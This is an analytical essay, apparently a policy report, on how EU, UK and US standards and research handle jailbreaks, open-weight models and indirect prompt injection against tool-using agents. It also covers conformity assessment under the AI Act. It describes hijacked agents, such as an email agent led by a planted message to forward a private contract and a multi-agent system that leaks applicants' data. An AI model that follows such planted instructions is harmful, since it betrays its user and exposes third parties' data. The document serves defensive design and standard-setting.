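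Testers should also measure how useful the answers are, because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of jailbreak. A standard that counts every forbidden answer equally would treat a confused answer as just as dangerous as a correct one. But a better jailbreak may reduce the model's abilities less, so a provider shouldn't rely on this loss of capability as a defense.

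### What the EU and the UK ask for

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 requires providers of the largest ones, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains these duties in more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily and may rely on it to show that they meet the duties until a harmonised standard exists.

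Signatories with such models agree to use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The Code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. Signatories must also assess how far someone could bypass the safeguards, and must normally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they search for a qualified one and find none. Unlike NIST, the Code puts jailbreaks under "safety" and uses "security" mainly for protecting a model's parameters from theft.

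The Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so two signatories with equally weak safeguards could reach opposite decisions about releasing a model.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps, from stating what the safeguards must achieve to explaining why the evidence and the plan for later checks are sufficient. UK AISI has also published an example argument that shows how the evidence might affect a decision. In it, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. This is more useful than a success rate alone, although the estimate depends on guesses about how persistent attackers are.

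Neither document specifies which attacks a model must resist. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to do so in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the standard contains only defences that other developers already use, so a company would struggle to argue that they are unattainable. FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, combining more than 60 publicly known techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI spent about $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding any.

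Such figures would help a customer, but FAR.AI and Anthropic define a "universal" attack differently. FAR.AI counts any attack that works on more than three quarters of the requests in one field, such as biology, while Anthropic's tests required answers to every question. An attack that got answers to seven of eight questions would be universal for FAR.AI but not for Anthropic. A standard needs a single definition, or companies will choose whichever makes their results look better.

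A model can also withstand all known techniques and still fail against experts. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that UK AISI found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and UK AISI's results suggest that a provider should meet that standard before paying for expert testing but not use it as a substitute.

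### Models with published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download and run the model. Most of the layers of defense then stop working. Users can leave out the classifiers, and the developer sees neither their accounts nor their questions. A repaired version doesn't replace the copies people already have. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, often at little cost compared with the original training.

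ETSI covers open-source models in one sentence, which states that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems involving them. It doesn't list the provisions and refers readers to a separate guide. Limits on API queries are an obvious candidate, because a downloaded model can run without the developer's API. Testing before release and publishing hashes are as practical for open-source models as for any others. Without a list, a developer could claim that almost any inconvenient duty is less applicable.

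There are good reasons to give developers who publish their models lighter duties. A standard shouldn't require developers to monitor users they can't see. Many published models come from small teams, and many are too weak to help a criminal much. Publication also lets outside researchers study attacks and defences without asking a company's permission, and lets a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another firm. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though not if the model has systemic risk.

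Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, and it gives an attacker full knowledge of the model and unlimited attempts. If the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, testing its refusals before publication would reveal almost nothing about the danger. The developer should assume that users will remove the safeguards, so it should remove them itself and measure what the model can then do. It should also try retraining the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker could.

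Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI kept closed, and added little to what other published models could do. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Comparing a model with other published models is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer does this, each could add a little danger and the total could become large. A standard should therefore also set a fixed limit on what a published model can do.

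Some protection can survive a model's publication if the developer limits what the model learns in training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The method is less suitable for preventing misuse in hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also part of ordinary programming.

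The duties should therefore depend on what a model can do without its safeguards. A small team with a weak model could run only a short test, while a developer of a very capable one would have to pass the full test with the safeguards removed. A company that builds a product on a published model can still add classifiers, monitor its users and repair faults. ETSI's definition of a developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so a business that retrains a downloaded model for its chatbot must have the retrained model tested, whatever the original developer did.

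## Agents that read outside content and use tools

Once a language model can send email, move money or run commands, its provider also has to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content the model will read. Unlike in jailbreaking, the user is usually the victim. Suspending accounts, which helps against jailbreakers, does not stop an attacker who has no account.

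An attack on an agent can cause a harmful action, such as a payment or a leaked file, that may be impossible to reverse. But ordinary software carries out the model's decisions, so the provider can also build defences there, such as blocking the transfer of a file. A standard for agents can therefore set requirements for the software as well as the model.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

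A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to the user or by putting markers around outside text, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. Developers also don't want a model to ignore every instruction in outside text, since a user may ask an agent to follow the installation guide on a web page. According to *AgentSys* (2026), improvements in following instructions, which agents need to do well, have made models more susceptible to prompt injection.

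Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as NIST's 2025 taxonomy does. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately so that it never treats the data as a command.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests they have similar fixes. He points out that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can usually repair such a program,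 but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model. A language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

David C's argument is convincing about models, but developers have more options when they design the whole system. They can keep outside text away from the part that chooses actions, much as a parameterised query keeps user input separate from a database command. He recommends safeguards of this kind, which constrain the system's actions without relying on a language model. A standard should therefore not accept training a model to ignore planted instructions as equivalent to separating those instructions from its tools.

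### One inbox, three defences

Suppose an email agent can read its owner's files and send email. The owner asks it to summarize the morning's 20 messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a private contract to an outside address.

A filter checks each message before the agent reads it and removes any that looks like an attack. If it catches the stranger's message, the agent summarises the other 19. If the stranger words the instruction in a way the filter doesn't recognise, the agent still has all its permissions when it reads the instruction and may forward the contract. The filter may also remove a harmless warning from the IT department that quotes an example prompt injection.

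Filters differ widely in how much they reduce an agent's ability to complete its tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested several filters against two fixed attacks. One cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, compared with 23 without a filter. Another let 2 attacks succeed, and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A simple pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks while under attack, down from 42.

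With a confirmation step, the agent may still try to follow the planted instruction, but the software needs the owner's approval before it sends any email. She wanted only a summary, so a request to send a contract to a stranger should surprise her. She might miss it if she had asked the agent to answer all her mail and this was the ninth confirmation in a row.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They add that an attacker may hide data in an outgoing message using invisible characters. They also advise against exempting emails to colleagues from approval, because an attacker may want the agent to ask a colleague to approve something. When the software displays a recipient and file name, it should take them from the actual command, since a manipulated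 model could write a misleading description.

In a third design, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any email. From the owner's request, a planning model writes a short program such as this one:

```
messages = read_inbox(today)
summary = reading_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_to_owner(summary)
```

The model that reads the stranger's message has no tools. An instruction planted in the message may mislead the model, but the program has no step that sends anything, including the contract.

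The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the reading model leave out a message from the bank or invent an urgent request. The software should also show the summary as plain text, because a link or image in it could send private data to an outside server.

### Designs that limit a deceived model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for such designs, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

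| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if he can influence the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about his own document |
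| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Distort what the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any model reads outside text | Distort the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Influence the query |

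The paper applies the patterns to ten kinds of application. An email assistant should lose little from a fixed plan in most uses, because the content of a message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A fixed plan protects a file-management assistant less well. Commands for finding and moving files look harmless, but an attacker could use them to copy private documents to a shared drive.

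CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program. The program calls a quarantined model when it needs to process outside text. The privileged model never receives the results, which stay in the program's variables.

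This protects the sequence of actions, a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the details of each action. If the owner asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested, the program has to read Bob's email to find out which one he wants. An attacker who has taken over Bob's account could ask for the company's salary list, and the program would send that instead.

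CaMeL has a second layer of protection for such cases. The software that runs the program, called an interpreter, records where each value came from and who may read it. Before the agent uses a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, so the agent could send Bob the salary list only if he was already allowed to see it. Somebody has to write these policies and keep the permissions accurate, which could be a lot of work for a company with thousands of shared files.

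### Results on AgentDojo, and the cost

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the simulated workplace that NIST also used for its agent-hijacking tests. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal. A program checks the outcome, such as whether an email was sent, so the test doesn't depend on a language model that the attack might also deceive. Testers report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

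*SecureClaw* (2026) compared its own defence with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against permission rules:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 356 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 337 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

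CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only half as many ordinary tasks as it did with either of the other defences. *Kairos* (2026), which ran CaMeL with its security policies switched on, reports similar results. On two models, attacks succeeded 0.2% and 0.4% of the time on average, and the agent completed between 37% and 41% of tasks. Both comparisons come from teams promoting a rival defence, so they had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could.

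Much of the performance loss comes from planning too early. An ordinary agent can decide what to do next after seeing a tool's output, but CaMeL's program has to anticipate the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a description of each tool's output before testing. Even then, the agent failed when a task turned out, halfway through, to need another step. For example, if an ordinary agent reads in a message that an invoice is in a shared folder, it can look there, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that possibility.

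Stronger models seem to lose less performance under this restriction. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran without CaMeL's security policies, which might have blocked more tasks. One of the researchers who ran them also helped create CaMeL.

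Agents that can't change their plans or permissions during a task could fail more often in ordinary work than on the AgentDojo benchmark. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change. Software developers often can't know which files they will need until they see an error message. The paper therefore argues that agents must be able to revise their plans. A model could help decide whether a revision is safe, but it should see only a short, structured description of the change, without the web page or email that prompted it.

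AgentDojo may also overstate how much security a defence provides, or fail to measure it. Debenedetti and colleagues intended testers to add attacks designed for each defence, but many testers use the same fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran an adapted version of the benchmark and found that, without any added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, while none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. CaMeL could not improve on the GPT-5.5 result, so the test could measure only CaMeL's drawbacks with that model. The team warns that stronger attacks might still work against GPT-5.5.

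Lighter permission rules can reduce task completion much less than CaMeL does. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent with such rules resisted every attack in a direct comparison with Progent and still completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks under attack. In a separate test that treated the model as compromised, attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 runs. This test is more informative for a standard because it measures what the rules prevent on their own.

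### What these designs leave unprotected

A system can still be vulnerable when every agent in it uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly handled as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

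The team fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. Averaged over five models, attacks in the adapted version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points. A standard that let providers certify agents one by one would miss this weakness, so providers should have to test the combination they sell.

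Even with a correct fixed plan, an attacker can influence which branch of the program runs. If the owner asks the agent to pay any overdue invoices, the plan already includes payment, so a false invoice marked "overdue" may be enough to trigger it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also accept the criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can miss when a value depends indirectly on outside text. The guarantee therefore depends on ordinary software being correct, and an assessor should examine that software.

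Other cases are hard because the user's wishes are unclear. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a recommendation to install a package. The package looks relevant to the task but is malicious. A person might make the same mistake, and the agent can't decide whether to install the package just by separating data from instructions. A company could instead keep a list of approved packages or have someone review new ones.

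*INFUSE* (2026) provides evidence against relying on permission rules alone. In its tests of command-line agents, neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL clearly reduced successful attacks, while a model trained to resist injections did. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models the team measured this on. The team limits its conclusion to its own adaptations and did not run the full CaMeL system. The result is still plausible because a command line can do almost anything, so a rule that permits its use may also permit the attack.

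### Injection rates in system cards

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The table gives figures from 2026 as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8; by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed for Opus 5; and by TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) for GPT-5.6.

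| Model | What the agent did | Who measured | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Anthropic | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operated a computer through its screen | Anthropic | 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200; 57.1% with 200 and safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Anthropic, using an attack tool from Gray Swan | 7.03% of single attempts; 2.09% with safeguards |
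| Claude Opus 5 | Used a browser | Anthropic | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coded, used tools and operated a screen | Anthropic, on a benchmark built with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI | 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Read outside content and used tools | OpenAI | 3.77% on average |

The developers made all these measurements themselves, although outsiders supplied some of the attacks and helped build one of the benchmarks. The two coding tests may have used different attacks, so their results don't establish that Opus 4.8 was less secure than Opus 4.6. The figures for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 aren't comparable either. OpenAI also reports that direct attacks through the chat window succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but a provider that quoted this figure for an agent would badly understate the risk.

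The improvement within one benchmark is better evidence. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But the benchmark used 1,130 saved attacks in 28 scenarios, and an attacker who studied Opus 5 might find better ones. Although the browser test found no successful attacks in its 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, if those scenarios were a random sample.

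Even a very low success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. At 0.2% per attempt, a stranger who sent 100 emails would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The result for 15 attempts was somewhat lower than independence would imply, so 100 attempts using the benchmark's attacks would probably have less than an 18% chance. Still, few people would let an agent send their medical records based on the 0.2% rate alone.

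### NIST's work on agents

NIST's latest draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102 E2026, covers attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. Vassilev and colleagues, who now include researchers from UK AISI and ElevenLabs, intend it to inform other standards and guides. A shared vocabulary would help, but providers would still need to know how well each mitigation has to work.

In February 2026, NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and it has published a concept paper on agent identity. If an agent has its own identity, a company can give it fewer permissions than its owner has and can tell from the logs which of them sent a file. Identity alone won't prevent a hijacking, because a hijacked agent, like the messaging agent that leaked the applicants' details, still has valid credentials and would pass any identity check.

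NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that adapts the SP 800-53 security controls to AI, could turn some of this into concrete measures. It proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems with several agents. Treating them separately makes sense because data can turn into instructions when one agent calls another. On 20 October 2026, NIST still listed both only as proposed uses, with no draft for either.

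### Permissions or robustness

A standard could require a robust model, strict permissions or both. Permission rules are easier to check. An assessor can try to make the software send a file to a forbidden address and see whether it blocks the transfer regardless of what the model has read. The result stays valid when the provider changes the model, as long as the surrounding software stays the same. The success rate of injection attacks applies only to one version of a model facing particular attackers, and a business that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it to lower that rate.

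Permission rules offer less protection when an agent needs broad powers, as *INFUSE* found with the command line. They also can't stop an attacker from distorting a summary. A more robust model helps in both cases without requiring the user to confirm anything. Providers therefore have good reason to want credit for robustness, but even if few injections succeed, they should still limit what the agent can do when one does.

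ETSI's rule limits a system's permissions to those its functions require. This is too weak for the email agent, which needs to read strangers' messages, open private files and send email. With only those permissions, it could still forward the contract.

David C describes a better rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send email from the owner's account, so an agent that has just read the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. Followed literally, the rule would stop the agent from replying to anyone outside the company. A standard could exempt actions that the owner specified before the agent read the message or confirms afterwards. If she asks the agent to reply to the stranger, it may do so, but it needs her confirmation to attach a file she didn't name.

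The standard should apply this rule to every action that could cause serious harm, and require the provider to list those actions. For other actions, a provider could use robustness tests to justify fewer confirmations, as long as the tests cover the whole attack budget. An agent that resists nearly all campaigns of 100 emails might be allowed to move messages between folders without asking. A coding agent that needs a command line should run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data, so that an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal little.

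## Who must show conformity, and for how long

An email agent usually involves several companies. One trains the language model, another builds the agent around it, and the user's employer connects it to her inbox and files. If a stranger's message causes the agent to leak a contract from those files, each company can blame another unless a standard has already assigned their duties.

### Roles along the supply chain

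ETSI's EN 304 223 uses three main roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys it in its own infrastructure or maintains it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps the data intact. In the example, the employer is the operator, and its records department, which decides what the agent may open, is the data custodian. ETSI also defines end-users and "affected entities", which don't necessarily interact with the system. A client whose contract is in the files would probably be an affected entity.

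A company can have more than one role. An employer that retrains the model on its own correspondence also becomes a developer, and could easily take on a developer's duties without realising it.

The AI Act's terms differ from ETSI's. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. ETSI notes that a developer in its sense can be a provider under the Act, and that an operator in its sense can be a deployer, or a provider if it changes the system. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* uses the Act's definition of "operator", which covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A contract that makes "the operator" responsible for updates should therefore name the company.

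### One weakness on its way to the user

Suppose the developer discovers that its email agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and can't fix the problem. Under provision 5.1.3-2, the developer "shall" tell the operator, so that the operator can include the threat in its own threat model. The employer might then stop the agent from opening invitations sent from outside the company. The employer "shall" also tell its staff about the threat.

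The warning may come late or never. The provision covers only identified threats, so a developer that never tested invitations has nothing to report. It also covers only threats that the developer "cannot" resolve, so a developer that plans a fix for next spring could argue that the duty doesn't apply yet, even though the agent is vulnerable until then. ETSI also sets no deadline for the warning.

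The content of the warning is another weak point, because ETSI only recommends that it describe the risk, the possible impact and what to do. A developer could meet the requirement by writing "the agent may be susceptible to prompt injection", which would give the employer no reason to check calendar invitations. Staff may see the warning only as a line in the terms of use.

Some people who need the warning aren't in the chain. The records department could move the most sensitive contracts out of the agent's reach, but 5.1.3-2 doesn't mention data custodians. The provisions also don't require the employer to report weaknesses to the developer. If its staff discover the weakness first, the employer may keep quiet, leaving the developer's other customers exposed.

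A standard could fix most of this by requiring a short notice within a fixed time. The notice would state which function is affected, what an attacker needs, what harm could follow and what the recipient should do. Operators and data custodians would get the technical details, while users would get only the instruction, such as "don't let the agent open invitations from strangers". Like published test results, the notice shouldn't include a working attack.

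### Routes to conformity under the AI Act

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the AI Act before selling it. Under Article 43, who does the assessment depends on the type of system. In some cases the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. In others, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

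| Example | Who assesses it | If no harmonised standard covers attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | The provider assesses itself, but has no presumption of conformity on attacks |
| A system that picks banned supporters out of a stadium crowd | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider needs a notified body |
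| AI that controls when a lift's doors close | Whoever assesses the lift under product law | The manufacturer can't use harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment |

The laboratory's gate would probably not be high-risk as a biometric system, because the Act's list excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Its maker may therefore have no duty under Article 15(5) to make the gate resist masks, although a customer can still require this in a contract.

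The presumption of conformity from a harmonised standard makes each route easier, although an authority with evidence that a product is insecure can still challenge it. Choosing an easier procedure doesn't lower a product's legal risk classification. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's May 2026 draft confirms that a system can still be high-risk when its manufacturer uses standards and internal control under product law.

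### If prEN 18282 is late

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers more time. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment and biometrics now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the postponement partly to late standards.

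If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027 as planned, providers of the listed uses will have less than 11 months before their duties start in December. The European Commission must then assess and cite the standard. The Commission says it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and has followed the committee's work closely, which should help it find problems early. But if the published standard needs corrections, it could easily still be uncited when the duties start.

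If the standard is late, the duties will still start on schedule unless the law is changed again. The provider of the recruitment software would then have to explain in its documentation why its threat model, measures and tests are sufficient. It could cite EN 304 223 or the published text of prEN 18282 as evidence of good practice, but neither would give it a presumption of conformity. The stadium system's provider would have a bigger problem, because it would need a notified body at the same time as its competitors. The Commission could also write "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption, but drafting them would take time too.

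Waiting for the standard is therefore risky. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the committee drafting the standards advises companies to keep working during the delay, because the requirements haven't changed. A provider that has already listed its attackers and tested against them will probably have little to redo when the final text appears.

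### A test method for EN 304 223

ETSI already has a method for testing whether consumer devices conform to a security standard. It published the standard, EN 303 645, in 2020 as a baseline for products such as internet-connected cameras and toys, and added the test method, TS 103 701, in August 2021. The manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets and supplies the details a tester needs. The tester then checks both the documents and the device. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying the method makes test results comparable.

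ETSI intends TS 104 216 to give auditors an agreed method for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. EN 304 223 lists it only as guidance, so a company can conform without following it. In January 2026, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development. Until auditors have an agreed method, they have to decide for themselves what evidence would satisfy a requirement such as "withstand adversarial AI attacks".

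Even with a good test method, conformity will be harder to test for AI systems than for consumer devices. The consumer standard mainly covers elementary attacks, such as guessing a factory password. A tester can buy two cameras and check whether they have the same password, and the result stays valid until the manufacturer changes its process. A tester checking whether an email agent resists prompt injections needs an attacker, an attack budget and a pass mark, and EN 304 223 provides none of these. ETSI could add them to TS 104 216, but that would put requirements in a guide that companies may ignore. It would be better to add them to EN 304 223 itself.

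### Why a certificate ages

A notified body's certificate under the AI Act is valid for up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. A provider's self-assessment has no expiry date, but the provider must keep its declaration up to date.

A test result can become outdated well within four years. About three months after one model's release, NIST's new attacks hijacked an unchanged agent far more often than the old ones had. Biometric laboratories that tested a face check in 2022 had no reason to include deepfake video, which FIDO added the following year. In both cases, an accurate original result could still have misled a buyer who read it later.

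Model updates can also weaken a defence, and a business that rents its model may not even know when the model changes.

A system can also become more dangerous without any change to its software. Suppose the online shop raises its chatbot's voucher limit from €50 to €500. The chance of tricking the chatbot may not change at first, but each success can now cost the shop ten times as much, and more people will try. If an employer lets its email agent pay invoices, a test of whether the agent leaks files doesn't show whether it can be tricked into making a payment.

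The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The update and the new payment function could qualify, but a newly discovered attack doesn't, because it doesn't change the system. The provider has to deal with new attacks through its monitoring after the sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that providers of high-risk systems still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for it. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

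### Maintenance and disclosure

Under provision 5.4.1 of EN 304 223, developers "shall" provide security updates where possible and notify operators, who "shall" deliver them to users. Developers also need a contingency plan for when they can't provide an update. For the calendar weakness, the plan could be as simple as a switch that stops the agent from reading invitations.

The duty to retest is weaker, because developers only "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A developer could therefore replace the whole model, skip the tests and still claim to have met this provision. An auditor might object that 5.2.5-1 requires testing for every model a developer releases, including updated ones. That seems the better reading, but the developer can reply that ETSI wrote a separate provision for updates and chose "should". The weaker wording is odd, because provision 5.1.3-1.1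 makes threat modelling compulsory when somebody changes a setting.

ETSI should require retesting after a major update and define "major". A workable definition would include any change to the model's parameters, hidden instructions, tools or permissions. Rerunning a saved set of attacks would be enough for small changes, but the developer should pay for new expert testing when it replaces the model or adds a tool that can cause serious harm.

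Provision 5.4.2, on monitoring, requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them and watch for changes in performance. An operator could therefore conform even if nobody read the logs that recorded an attack.

Outsiders will discover some weaknesses first. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires developers and operators to publish a "clear and accessible" policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The consumer standard is more specific. It requires manufacturers to give contact information and state how soon they will acknowledge a report and send updates. It also requires them to publish how long they will support the product. ETSI should have carried both requirements over to AI.

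A researcher who gets a shop's chatbot to award an undeserved voucher may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in the shop's software, so an AI vulnerability disclosure policy should require whichever company receives the report to forward it to the other. The policy should also state whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities and how many times an attack has to work. Otherwise a company could try the attack once, see it fail and close the report, even though the attack works one time in five.

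### Continuous auditing

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) proposes automated checks throughout a system's life in place of occasional audits. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something like this, though it acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't mandate this approach.

The provider first lists the requirements that apply to the system, which can come from laws, standards, customers or its own policies. It translates them into measurements of qualities such as accuracy, robustness, privacy and security, sets thresholds, and has stakeholders approve the plan. Software then collects evidence such as log files, model parameters and data samples. It compares the results with the thresholds, reports any failures and updates the system's conformity status.

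For the email agent, the software might run 500 saved injections every night and report a failure if more than 1% succeed. If an update broke a defence, the provider could know by the next morning. But if the true success rate were 0.5%, the result would exceed the limit by chance on about 4% of nights, or 15 a year. The provider should therefore repeat a failed test before suspending the agent, and the rules for repeating it should be fixed in advance so that the provider can't keep trying until the agent passes.

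A new assessment cycle can be planned, as with a scheduled review or a system update, or it can start in response to an event. ETSI's examples of such events are significant changes in the data, falling performance and security anomalies, all of which occur in the provider's own system. If a researcher publishes an attack on a competitor's agent, it won't appear in the provider's logs. ETSI's broader term, "emergent risks", could include such an attack, but the specification should explicitly list it as a trigger.

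The approval of the measurements has the same problem, because stakeholders approve them at the start and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. The software could therefore run the same 500 attacks for years and report conformity every night while attackers use better ones. ETSI wants providers to adapt their measurements to new technology and risks, so a provider that follows the document's intent would replace old attacks, but a standard should set a deadline for doing so.

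The provider can use the results to assess itself, share them with an outside assessor, or give a certification body constant access to them. ETSI calls the last option a "living certificate", because the body's software could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. This would be much better than a certificate that nobody reviews for four years. However, the provider still designs the measurements and supplies the evidence, so the certification body should choose some of the attacks and keep them secret from the provider until it runs them.

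### Paperwork, cost and access

A company can satisfy many of the provisions in EN 304 223 with a policy, an inventory or a plan, which partly supports the common complaint that security standards lead companies to produce documents instead of secure products. But some documents are necessary for security, because a developer that doesn't know what it trained on can't remove poisoned data. Assessors can check whether records are useful by trying them out. They might pick a web page and ask whether the developer trained on it, or ask the operator to restore last month's version of the system the same afternoon.

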